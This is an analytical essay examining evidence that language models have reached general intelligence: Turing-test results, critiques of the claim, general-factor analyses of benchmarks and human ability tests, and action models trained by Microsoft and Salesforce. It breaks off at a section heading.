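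Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* article) used the version of the Turing test that most researchers now treat as standard, in which a person and a machine both try to convince an interrogator that they are human. They had their main result by March 2025 and published the full study as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers, who each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with both witnesses at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages.

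Some models received only a basic prompt, which told them they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator they were human, and gave them recent news and details of the game. Others received a "persona" prompt, which added instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give 50%.

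| Machine | Undergraduates | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona prompt, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person significantly more often than chance in both groups. Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 15-minute conversations and 205 new online workers. They used GPT-5 because OpenAI had since withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%.

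This is better evidence than earlier studies offered. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argued that short tests in the easier format, where the interrogator talks to only one witness, show only that developers can optimise a system for a very simple game. The direct comparison with a person and the longer replication answer much of that objection. Nobody has yet shown that models would pass an hour of questioning by experts with money at stake. Jones and Bergen suggest trying longer tests, expert interrogators and rewards.

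It is less clear that the test measures intelligence. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing its weights, so the improvement can't have come from a more capable network. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. That defends the claim that GPT-4.5 passed, but the difference in win rate with and without the persona prompt is still informative. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be worse at working out how to do so.

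Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test is better understood as a test of humanlikeness than as a direct test of intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about things like opinions, emotions and experiences in half of them, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance was one of the more reliable signs of a real person, so a model that displayed all its knowledge would have been recognisable as an AI. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI.

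They reject the idea that GPT-4.5 won by superficial tricks alone, since it had to seem more human than most of the real people it competed against. But it could do that without solving any hard problems, because hardly anyone gave it any. The result supports the claim that models converse as people do, which is how Chen and colleagues use it, but their claim about expert ability needs other evidence.

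### Language as a general task

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president who thinks breadth alone makes a system an AGI, reaches the same conclusion by looking at how models learn. Like a chess engine, a language model trains on a single task, but predicting the next word requires some knowledge of everything people write about. Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

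The argument's weak point is the word "masters". A phone keyboard also predicts the next word, but nobody thinks it has general intelligence. Training on this task can make a system general but does not guarantee it, so researchers still have to check what each model has learned.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, offered that evidence in 2023. They described five ways in which the models of the day were general:

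- **Topics:** training text covers any subject that people have written about online.
- **Tasks:** one model can summarise, translate, explain, answer questions and tell stories.
- **Modalities:** some models process images, sound or video as well as text, and some connect to robots.
- **Languages:** models can translate even between two languages for which their training data contains no example translations.
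- **Instructability:** a user can describe a new task in the prompt, and the model will attempt it.

Instructability matters most to their argument. They give the example of "equiantonyms", opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate". A user can explain the word and ask for more pairs, even though no engineer planned for that request. They argue that this ability separates a language model from a system trained on a long list of tasks that engineers chose. They admit that the models of 2023 invented court cases and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but regard these as flaws in a general system.

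Agüera y Arcas has since made a broader claim. According to an interview by MIT's Poggio Lab, his 2025 book treats intelligence as prediction, in any material, from the first self-replicating molecules onwards. Language models are intelligent by that definition, but a sceptic can reject it. The 2023 argument is more persuasive because it rests on what models can do.

The debate began in 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about an early version of GPT-4. *Levels of AGI* cites it for the view that the latest models already showed "sparks" of AGI, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig for the stronger view that they were AGI. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and *Sparks* matters mainly as an early step towards the argument that Chen and colleagues made in 2026. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*,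 Marcus (2023) replied to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig within about a week, and recalled that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had reportedly thought computer vision could be solved in one summer.

### Whether equal treatment is fair

Chen and colleagues demand equal treatment of machines and people, but the same behaviour can be weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who are on their side, give an example. When a person passes a law exam, we assume that she can handle many related questions, because few people pass without that ability. Developers often tune a model to the exact types of question on the exam, so its pass is weaker evidence of its other abilities.

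Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who commented on Daily Nous, makes the point more generally. Shoppers can tell at a glance that a pear grew on a tree. If they learned that a factory had spent years making imitation pears, they would have to look more closely, and doing so wouldn't be prejudice. We likewise know that engineers built language models to produce the sort of text people write, and an inference to the best explanation has to take that into account.

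Maudlin also uses an old thought experiment to show that behaviour can't be the definition of intelligence. In it, a table lists every possible conversation up to some length, with a sensible reply to each. A program that only looked up replies in the table could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. No such table could exist in practice, because an interrogator typing only 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 could produce 10^300 different inputs, while the visible universe contains about 10^80 atoms.

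Maudlin says the table's size doesn't matter, and he is right if the aim is a definition. But Chen and colleagues need only the best explanation of what real models do. A table too large for anyone to store can't explain that, so a critic has to say what else the models might be doing.

### Performance and mechanism

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, suggest instead that models produce increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations of intelligent behaviour. Their essay expands a reply they published in *Nature*. They point out that different processes can produce the same output, and cite a 1964 experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons went on to sort photographs they had never seen, but few people would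 conclude that pigeons can reason flexibly. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a study in which language models often rated news sources as people did but used different criteria.

This objection could mean that a system with a different process will fail when conditions change, as the pigeons would if they had to sort photographs by century. Testers can check that by changing the conditions. The objection could also mean that a system with the wrong process isn't intelligent, however well it copes with such changes. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call this kind of criticism "prescriptive" because it adds a rule about how a system must work. They reply that passing a good test should be enough, and that if it isn't, critics should improve the test.

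Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, and that some writers have weakened it to mean high scores on known tests. They are right that high scores on familiar exams don't show robustness. But they cite Legg and Hutter's formula as a standard definition, and it scores an agent only by the rewards it earns, so an intelligent agent and a look-up table that behaved identically would get the same score. The original standard may be more demanding than Chen and colleagues', but it doesn't require a particular mechanism either.

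*Turing cycles*, a blog post on the *Nature* article, objects that Chen and colleagues argue for "general intelligence" and then switch to "AGI", which many people use to mean superintelligence. The post also describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, likewise reject a single scale of intelligence. They expect AI to be superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, which they call "strange intelligence". A plain "yes" hides that pattern, even if each piece of evidence for it is sound.

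### Only one black box

Chen and colleagues treat people and models as black boxes and judge both by their outputs. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that only the human mind is a black box. He says we attribute intelligence to people because we don't fully understand how their minds work and have no rival explanation for what they say and do. In his view, we already have a sufficient explanation for a language model's behaviour, which is that developers optimised it statistically to predict the next token. He argues that to establish AGI, someone would have to show that this mechanism can't fully account for a system's behaviour.

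No machine could meet this requirement. Everything a computer does results from its mechanism, and presumably the same is true of a brain. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely, we would no longer have a reason, under Vannacci's rule, to call each other intelligent.

He also treats knowledge of how developers train a network as if it explained what the trained network does. Evolution by natural selection explains how brains came about, but not how a person plans a holiday. Similarly, training to predict the next token doesn't fully explain how a model solves a new mathematical problem. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article, told Erika Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how language models' abilities emerged. Vannacci accepts that it is hard to trace how a model produces a particular output, but he regards that as complexity rather than mystery.

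His letter still identifies a real difference between models and people. Researchers can copy a model, inspect its weights and rerun it with one component switched off, but they can do little of this with a living person. This gives them evidence about models beyond behaviour, and it would be strange to ignore it.

### The philosophical objection

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) thinks that no amount of behaviour could settle the matter. He first objects that defining intelligence as the ability to do cognitive tasks is circular if "cognitive tasks" means tasks that require intelligence. Chen and colleagues could avoid the circularity by listing the tasks, and they do mention mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work.

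But Feser also says that such a definition can't distinguish real intelligence from a copy, just as a miner can't prove he has found gold by defining gold as a yellow metal, because pyrite, or fool's gold, would also fit that definition. For Feser, intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. He sees skill at mathematics or language as a result of intelligence.

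Feser then argues that computers can only simulate this. He compares AI to a stage magician's trick, which we know isn't real magic however good it is, because it relies on sleight of hand. In his view, an algorithm responds to the physical form of the symbols it processes and not to their meaning, so a better algorithm only makes the simulation more convincing.

The comparison with magic assumes what Feser needs to prove. Sleight of hand can't amount to real magic because real magic would, by definition, need something beyond ordinary physical means. The two sides disagree about whether intelligence needs that too. Neurons, too, respond to chemicals and voltages rather than meanings, yet people understand things. Feser's case against AI depends on a longer argument about human thought in his book *Immortal Souls*.

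Chen and colleagues also make an assumption. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces their argument to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Functionalism is a respectable position in philosophy, but it is still disputed. The title of the *Nature* article includes the claim that "the evidence is clear". That may be true of the evidence about what models can do, but this evidence doesn't show that functionalism is true.

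### Which criticisms have aged

Some of these criticisms depend on what models could do when the criticisms were written. Quattrociocchi and colleagues played down early AI proofs of open mathematical problems, partly because some of the problems were obscure rather than deep. That objection does not apply to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which OpenAI announced a proof in September 2026. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also called models brittle outside familiar tests, but Astra has since done well on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. Their economic evidence comes from studies published between 2023 and 2025, before Astra could operate a computer through its screen. The arithmetic mistakes that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conceded in 2023 are even more dated.

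Their complaint about reliability has held up better, because users can't work out from a higher average score which answers to trust. Chen and colleagues note that people also have false memories and often assert them confidently. A commenter on Daily Nous replies that a philosophy professor can usually say roughly where her answers might be weak, whereas a language model's mistakes are unpredictable. Testers could settle this by asking experts and models to rate their own answers and comparing the ratings with the errors.

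Feser's main argument doesn't depend on capability. He could accept that a model does every job in the economy and still say it only simulates intelligence. Vannacci's argument depends on capability almost as little, since the only evidence he would accept is behaviour that the model's mechanism can't explain. For the same reason, we can't use either argument to predict what a model will fail to do. A reader of Feser's blog asked whether there was any behaviour that computers would never manage because they lack intelligence. If there isn't, Feser could be right about minds and OpenAI could still build AGI as its charter defines it, since that definition requires only that a system outperform people at paid work.

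## Human intelligence tests and the search for a general factor

Psychologists have inferred intelligence from behaviour for more than a century, and they have a more exact method than conversation. They give many people many different tests and measure how the scores correlate. Researchers have now applied this method to language models, and some have given models the tests written for people.

### How psychologists infer general intelligence

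In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic. Spearman proposed that a single quantity, which he called *g* for general intelligence, explained the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. This factor also predicts their education, job performance and health.

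Later psychologists added more specific abilities below *g*. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), named after three of them, has *g* at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities in the middle and narrow abilities at the bottom. Broad abilities include reasoning about new problems and knowledge built up over a lifetime, and narrow abilities include remembering pairs of words. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians use follow this scheme.

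Psychologists still disagree about what *g* is. Some think it is a real cause of test scores, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain, while others think it only summarises them. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that a common factor would appear even without a common cause, if each test drew on many small abilities and any two tests happened to share some of them.

Both sides agree on how to calculate *g*. The calculation requires the scores of many people because *g* describes how people differ from one another.

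### A worked example

Suppose four hypothetical models take four tests, each scored out of 100. Model A has 1 billion weights, and each later model has ten times as many as the one before.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Vocabulary | Maths | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| C | 100 | 60 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| D | 1,000 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 80 |

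1. **Measure how each pair of tests goes together.** The average on every test is 50. In maths, the four models are −30, −10, +30 and +10 from that average, and in law they are −30, +10, −10 and +30. Multiplying these model by model and adding the results gives 800. Dividing by 2,000, the most that the sum could be with scores spread out like this, gives a correlation of 0.4. The other five pairs have correlations between 0.4 and 0.8.
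2. **Find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most between models.** This is the first principal component, the simplest version of a common factor. A computer finds weights of 0.58 for vocabulary, 0.48 each for maths and coding, and 0.44 for law.
3. **Work out how much variation the sum captures.** Here it captures 73%. If the tests were unrelated, it would capture only about 25%.

The models rank A, B, C, D on the factor, and its correlation with the logarithm of model size is above 0.99. The scores and the factor would be identical whether bigger models had more of some general ability or each network had four separate parts, one for each test, that all grew with its size. Training data could have the same effect, because a company that collects ten times as much text usually gets more legal cases, code and mathematics.

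One check is to subtract from each score the part predicted by size alone. In this example, no two tests are positively correlated after this subtraction, so size explains the whole factor.

A strong factor does not make any model an AGI. If every score in the example were divided by 20, the best model would get only 4 out of 100, but all the correlations and the 73% would stay the same.

### One number for every model

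Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has built a capability scale on the assumption that one number is nearly enough. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who had a practical problem. Benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so old and new models rarely take the same ones. Ho and colleagues linked the benchmarks together with this formula:

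score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, with 50% where capability equals difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities of 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 2 and α = 4, the formula predicts scores of about 17% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5.

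They fitted all the values at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They write that the assumption that capability is a single number is "of course not the case", but the predictions were fairly good for benchmarks with plenty of data. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

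The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method on a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI gives these values, each with a range that expresses its uncertainty:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
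| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

The intervals for the three 2026 models overlap, so their order is uncertain. The values look like IQs, which compare a person with other people, but this index compares models only with one another. It therefore shows that the best models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, but not how close they are to human level.

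Other researchers also find one dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In an earlier study of 591 models, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac put the figure at 66%. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks ranked models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was nearly as high for benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) as for those of the same kind (0.79). Epoch warns that such correlations are higher when the models span many years, because a 2025 model outscores a 2019 one on almost any test.

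Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for the dominant factor, which would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

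The difference matters for the AGI claim because a deep world is the only one in which a high index would be a reason to expect success on tasks the model wasn't trained for.

The article gives a small piece of evidence for the contingent view. Besides the general factor, Epoch found a weaker second factor that separated Claude models from the rest. At the time, Claude models were relatively good at operating software but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. This fits Anthropic's known focus on coding and suggests that the investment did not carry over fully to other abilities. But the second factor was only borderline statistically significant. A better test would check whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual ability followed the general factor. However, outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which abilities are unusual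 for it.

### The rise and fall of G

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute asked whether the common factor has changed over time. He calls the factor G when it comes from models, to distinguish it from *g* in people. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of the possible scores were available. His main analysis therefore covers the 19 models with results on all five of these:

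- MMLU, which tests general knowledge
- GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems in arithmetic
- MATH, which consists of competition problems
- HumanEval, a programming test
- GPQA Diamond, which asks graduate-level science questions.

G accounted for 90% of the variation in benchmark scores. Some of this is only because newer models are better at everything, so Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below it. G then accounted for 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, so release dates don't fully explain the factor. Model size could still explain much of it, because companies often release large and small models at about the same time.

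Krakauer also analysed two periods separately. G accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among those from April to September 2024. The figure was 64% for the period after that, when reasoning models arrived, but he had only four models from that period, with scores on a smaller set of four benchmarks.

He thinks G was strong at first because every company was training larger networks on more text, so models differed mainly in how far they had got. It weakened as companies began to specialise in areas such as long reasoning or tool use. In his view, AI is heading towards many specialised abilities under a general one, rather than a single general intelligence. He would rather researchers measured how many dimensions a system's intelligence has than argued about AGI.

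The evidence that G weakened is itself weak. Each of the two main periods includes only seven models. A statistical test found a break in early 2024, but it compared groups that shared nearly all their models, a limitation Krakauer points out. The benchmarks were also getting too easy. When several models score above 90%, the remaining differences between them are partly luck, and luck on one test isn't correlated with luck on another. G would then appear to weaken even if no company had specialised.

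Krakauer also looked for a second factor by shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times to see how large a factor chance would produce. In every analysis, G was much larger than the factors produced by chance, but the second factor was not larger than chance in any of them. The last period had only four models, too few for this test.

Krakauer's method would produce negative correlations even if there were no trade-offs between abilities. When he removed G from the scores, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and he concluded that gains in one ability came at the expense of another. But G is almost an average of the five tests. A model that scores above its own average on some tests must score below it on others, so removing the average creates negative correlations. With five tests of equal weight and similar leftover variation, the correlations would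 average −0.25 without any trade-off, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

Even a real fall in G would not be evidence against AGI. Between his two main periods, models became more different from one another while their average performance rose from 59% to 80%. In the same way, a class of good all-rounders might develop favourite subjects. Judging how general a single model is requires examining its abilities one by one.

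### Ten abilities and one total

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do this with CHC theory. Their authors include Kevin McGrew, a leading expert on the theory, as well as Gary Marcus and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They divide this into ten broad abilities worth 10% each, so an AGI would score 100%. The paper appeared in October 2025 and scored two models:

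| Ability (each out of 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

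GPT-5 has a jagged profile, meaning that some of its abilities are far stronger than others. It got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories.

People score a system by judging whether it can do a large number of tasks, rather than by running an automatic benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues describe these tasks with example questions and sometimes a pass mark. For science, a system earns the full 2% if it gets a top grade in two of the American advanced school exams in physics, chemistry and biology, and checks find no memorised answers. Graders can use new tests as old ones leak into training data. This flexibility makes the framework harder to game, but it also means that two careful graders may give the same model different scores.

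To earn marks for memory storage, a system must recall things like an address that a user mentioned earlier in the day or the ending of a novel draft from yesterday. GPT-5 can take in a very long text at once, but Hendrycks and colleagues count this as working memory. They regard using long inputs to make up for missing long-term memory as a workaround that creates an illusion of generality, and they don't accept database search as a full substitute either. Brockman would probably be more generous, since he thinks it is a detail whether a system learns through notes or through its weights.

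GPT-5's total of 57% depends on weighting the ten abilities equally. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each, and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%, the total would rise to about 74%. If the three kinds of memory counted for 20% each instead, it would fall to about 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

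Adding the marks is a bigger problem, because it lets a strength make up for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% in total but zero for memory storage, which would have a kind of amnesia. They also compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. If that comparison is right, a sum is the wrong formula. Multiplying the ten marks would give GPT-5 a total of zero, which seems too harsh for such a useful system, but the sum of 57% doesn't show that at least one mark is zero. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the full profile.

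Neither total is strong evidence about the models of late 2026, because Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the framework's website when it was archived in August 2026. Epoch's index suggests that later models would do better on the parts that ordinary benchmarks cover, but it can't show whether they would get any marks for memory storage. An ability that every model in a comparison lacks has no effect on a common factor, because it creates no differences between the models.

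### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a model

Tom Sühr and colleagues think such scores are easy to misread. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* compares giving AI human tests to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Their argument depends on a property called measurement invariance. Psychologists often model a person's score on one test question like this:

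X = α + λξ + ε

Here ξ (xi) is the hidden ability, λ (lambda) is how strongly the question depends on it, α is the expected score when ξ is zero, and ε (epsilon) is random variation. A test is invariant between two groups if people with the same ability have the same probability of each score, whichever group they belong to. Otherwise, equal scores across the groups may not mean equal ability.

For example, repeating seven digits backwards is a good test of memory in people, because they have to hold the digits in mind. A language model has the digits in its input the whole time. If two models differ on this task, the difference may not come from memory, so λ for memory could be high in people and close to zero in models.

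Sühr and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from personality questionnaires. These often include opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and some models tend to give both the same answer. If a model answers 4 out of 5 to both, the scoring reverses the second answer to 2, and the average is 3. The model has contradicted itself, but its score looks like a typical human personality. Ability tests are less open to this problem because the answer to a sum is right or wrong whoever gives it, but a right answer doesn't show which ability produced it.

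Haznitrama and colleagues provide evidence about ability. They adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use with patients and gave them to ten models:

- **Raven's matrices:** find the missing piece of a pattern.
- **Spatial working memory:** search boxes for hidden tokens without opening the same box needlessly.
- **Wisconsin card sorting:** work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback, and notice when it changes.

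In the token search task, 11 people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, so the hard part for them was remembering. The models always had the full record, but several still scored close to zero on the hardest version with images. GPT-5's score on an image version rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. On Raven's matrices, people did much better with pictures than with text, while models tended to do better with text.

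The researchers then compared which versions of the tasks were hard for each test-taker. Two people typically agreed with a correlation of 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro matched the human pattern equally well, and GPT-5 came close at 0.72. The other eight models either showed no such agreement or tended to do worse on the versions that were easier for people. So for most of the models, the tests did not measure quite the same thing as they do in people. The two exceptions were the strongest models in the study, so the mismatch may shrink as models improve, but a study with 11 people and no models from 2026 can't establish that. Even a model that has difficulty with the same versions as people may solve them in a different way.

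Defenders of human tests can reply that a profile is useful even without measurement invariance. Someone choosing a model for a long project needs to know that it forgets yesterday's conversation, whether or not psychologists would call this a memory deficit. Haznitrama and colleagues likewise see the mismatches as clues to what models still lack. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for comparing models, and one of their co-authors, Olawale Salaudeen, also helped write *A Definition of AGI*.

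This reply works if the profile is a checklist of what a system can and can't do, but it doesn't justify treating the score as a measure of hidden abilities that predict performance elsewhere. A high score, like a pass in a law exam, is weaker evidence of related abilities in a model than in a person. Failures also need careful interpretation, because a model that fails a visual puzzle may have misread the picture rather than reasoned badly.

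Researchers can check whether models' scores on a human test predict their performance on other tests, and the early results are mixed. Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, though only six models had taken both. Scores on card sorting, which is supposed to measure mental flexibility, had a correlation of only 0.24 with scores on a test of how well models switch between tasks in a conversation. With ten models, a correlation that weak can't be distinguished from chance.

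## What gains on specialised tasks show

Most announcements of progress towards AGI rest on a higher score on one kind of task rather than on a set of ability tests. A company can raise such a score by improving the model in general or by training it for that task. Teams at Microsoft and Salesforce that built action models in 2024 described their methods in enough detail to show where the gains came from.

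### Microsoft's action model

*Large Action Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes turning a small language model into one that operates Microsoft Word. It calls the move from producing language to taking actions "a critical step towards achieving AGI".

The tasks came from software manuals, the how-to site WikiHow, and a 1% sample of a year's Bing searches that mentioned programs such as Word and Excel. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, turned this material into 29,182 tasks, each with a step-by-step plan. It also wrote harder variants, which brought the total to 76,672. For example, it changed a request for a drop-down list in Excel into a request for a list whose options depend on the choice made in another list.

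A plan such as "select the text and click Highlight" can't run until somebody specifies which text in which document. The researchers' software therefore matched tasks to template Word files, had GPT-4 fill in the details, and carried out the clicks in Word. It discarded attempts that caused an error. GPT-4o then examined the screenshots and the changed document, and rejected attempts that hadn't completed the task. This left 2,192 recorded successes, and the researchers set aside 435 of them for testing.

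They trained the model in four stages, starting from Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights:

1. **Plans:** the model learned to write a plan for a given task.
2. **Imitation:** it learned to predict the next action at each step of the 1,757 recorded successes that were left for training.
3. **Exploration:** it attempted 2,284 tasks that GPT-4o had failed and completed 496 of them. The researchers added these successes to the training data.
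4. **Rewards:** the researchers trained a second model to score actions, counting every step of a successful attempt as +1 and every step of a failed one as −1. They then used its scores to adjust the action model. This is a crude signal, since one wrong click at the end of an attempt gives all the good steps before it a −1.

In the offline test, the model had to choose the same actions as the recording, and a task counted as a success only if every step was right. Success rose from 35.6% after the first stage to 76.8% after imitation, 79.3% after exploration and 81.2% after the last stage. In the live test, the models worked in Word through a harness called UFO, and GPT-4o judged whether they had completed each task. The action model received only text, such as the names of buttons, while GPT-4o was tested both with and without screenshots.

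| Model | Offline success | Live success | Live time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action model, text only | 81.2% | 71.0% | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4o, text only | 67.2% | 63.0% | 86 seconds |
| GPT-4o, with screenshots | not tested | 75.5% | 96 seconds |
| GPT-4o mini, text only | 62.3% | 57.8% | 35 seconds |
| GPT-4o mini, with screenshots | not tested | 66.7% | 46 seconds |

The action model beat GPT-4o when neither had screenshots. With screenshots, GPT-4o did better, but with 435 tasks, a gap of up to about six points could easily be due to chance. The action model's clearest advantage was speed, since it took about a third as long.

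This is a real engineering success, but it is weak evidence of general ability. The test tasks came from the same pool as the training tasks and used the same document templates. The pool also contained only tasks that the data-collection software had already completed, so the test left out the hardest ones. By the paper's count, the training data for the third stage consists of the 496 new successes and all 2,192 earlier ones, a total that includes the 435 test tasks. If the researchers didn't remove those tasks, the gains from the last two stages partly reflect practice on the test itself, though the score after imitation does not.

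Some of the gap may also come from the action model having learned the conventions of the test. In the offline test, GPT-4o chose the right kind of operation 94% of the time, close to the action model's 98%. But GPT-4o correctly reported whether the task was finished only 52% of the time, compared with 99% for the action model, which had been trained on many examples of what counts as finished in this setup.

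Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model is narrow and present this as an advantage, because a model that does fewer things can be smaller and faster. They also warn that an action model trained on one version of a program may fail when the program changes, and that collecting data for each new program is expensive. Their remark about AGI is therefore best read as claiming that an AGI would need to act as well as talk. That is plausible, but a model that can act only in Word is still narrow.

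### Function calls at Salesforce

*xLAM* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) presents five action models, trained at Salesforce, that mainly produce function calls. The largest is built on a version of Mistral's biggest open model. The researchers converted many existing datasets to one format, then shuffled and reworded the examples so that the models wouldn't depend on a particular order or phrasing. They also generated 60,000 new examples from 3,673 real software functions and ran the calls to check that they worked.

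In September 2024 the largest xLAM model took first place on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard with 87.31%, ahead of a version of GPT-4 with 85.79%. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this, because the leaderboard had added questions from real users that appeared after the models were trained. The gain in function calling carried over to new examples.

Another of their experiments shows how much a familiar format can matter. ToolQuery is a set of 60 tasks in which a model looks up information about weather, films and academic research. The researchers ran it in its original form, then again with the instructions in the format they had used for training.

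| Model | Original format | xLAM's training format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Largest xLAM model | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 63.3% | 36.6% |

The lookups were the same, but the new format reversed the order of the top two models. Zhang and colleagues attribute xLAM's steadiness to its training on this format. That training isn't the whole explanation, since two smaller xLAM models had it too and also did worse in the new format. Still, someone who saw only the right-hand column would conclude that xLAM was much better than GPT-4 at looking things up.

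The leaderboard can mislead in a similar way. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 61.89% when it used the built-in function-calling format, but 80.88% when it received the same kind of task as an ordinary written prompt. Zhang and colleagues use the lower score when they point out that their smallest model, with about 1 billion weights, beat the much larger Claude with 75.43%.

### General models and computer use since 2024

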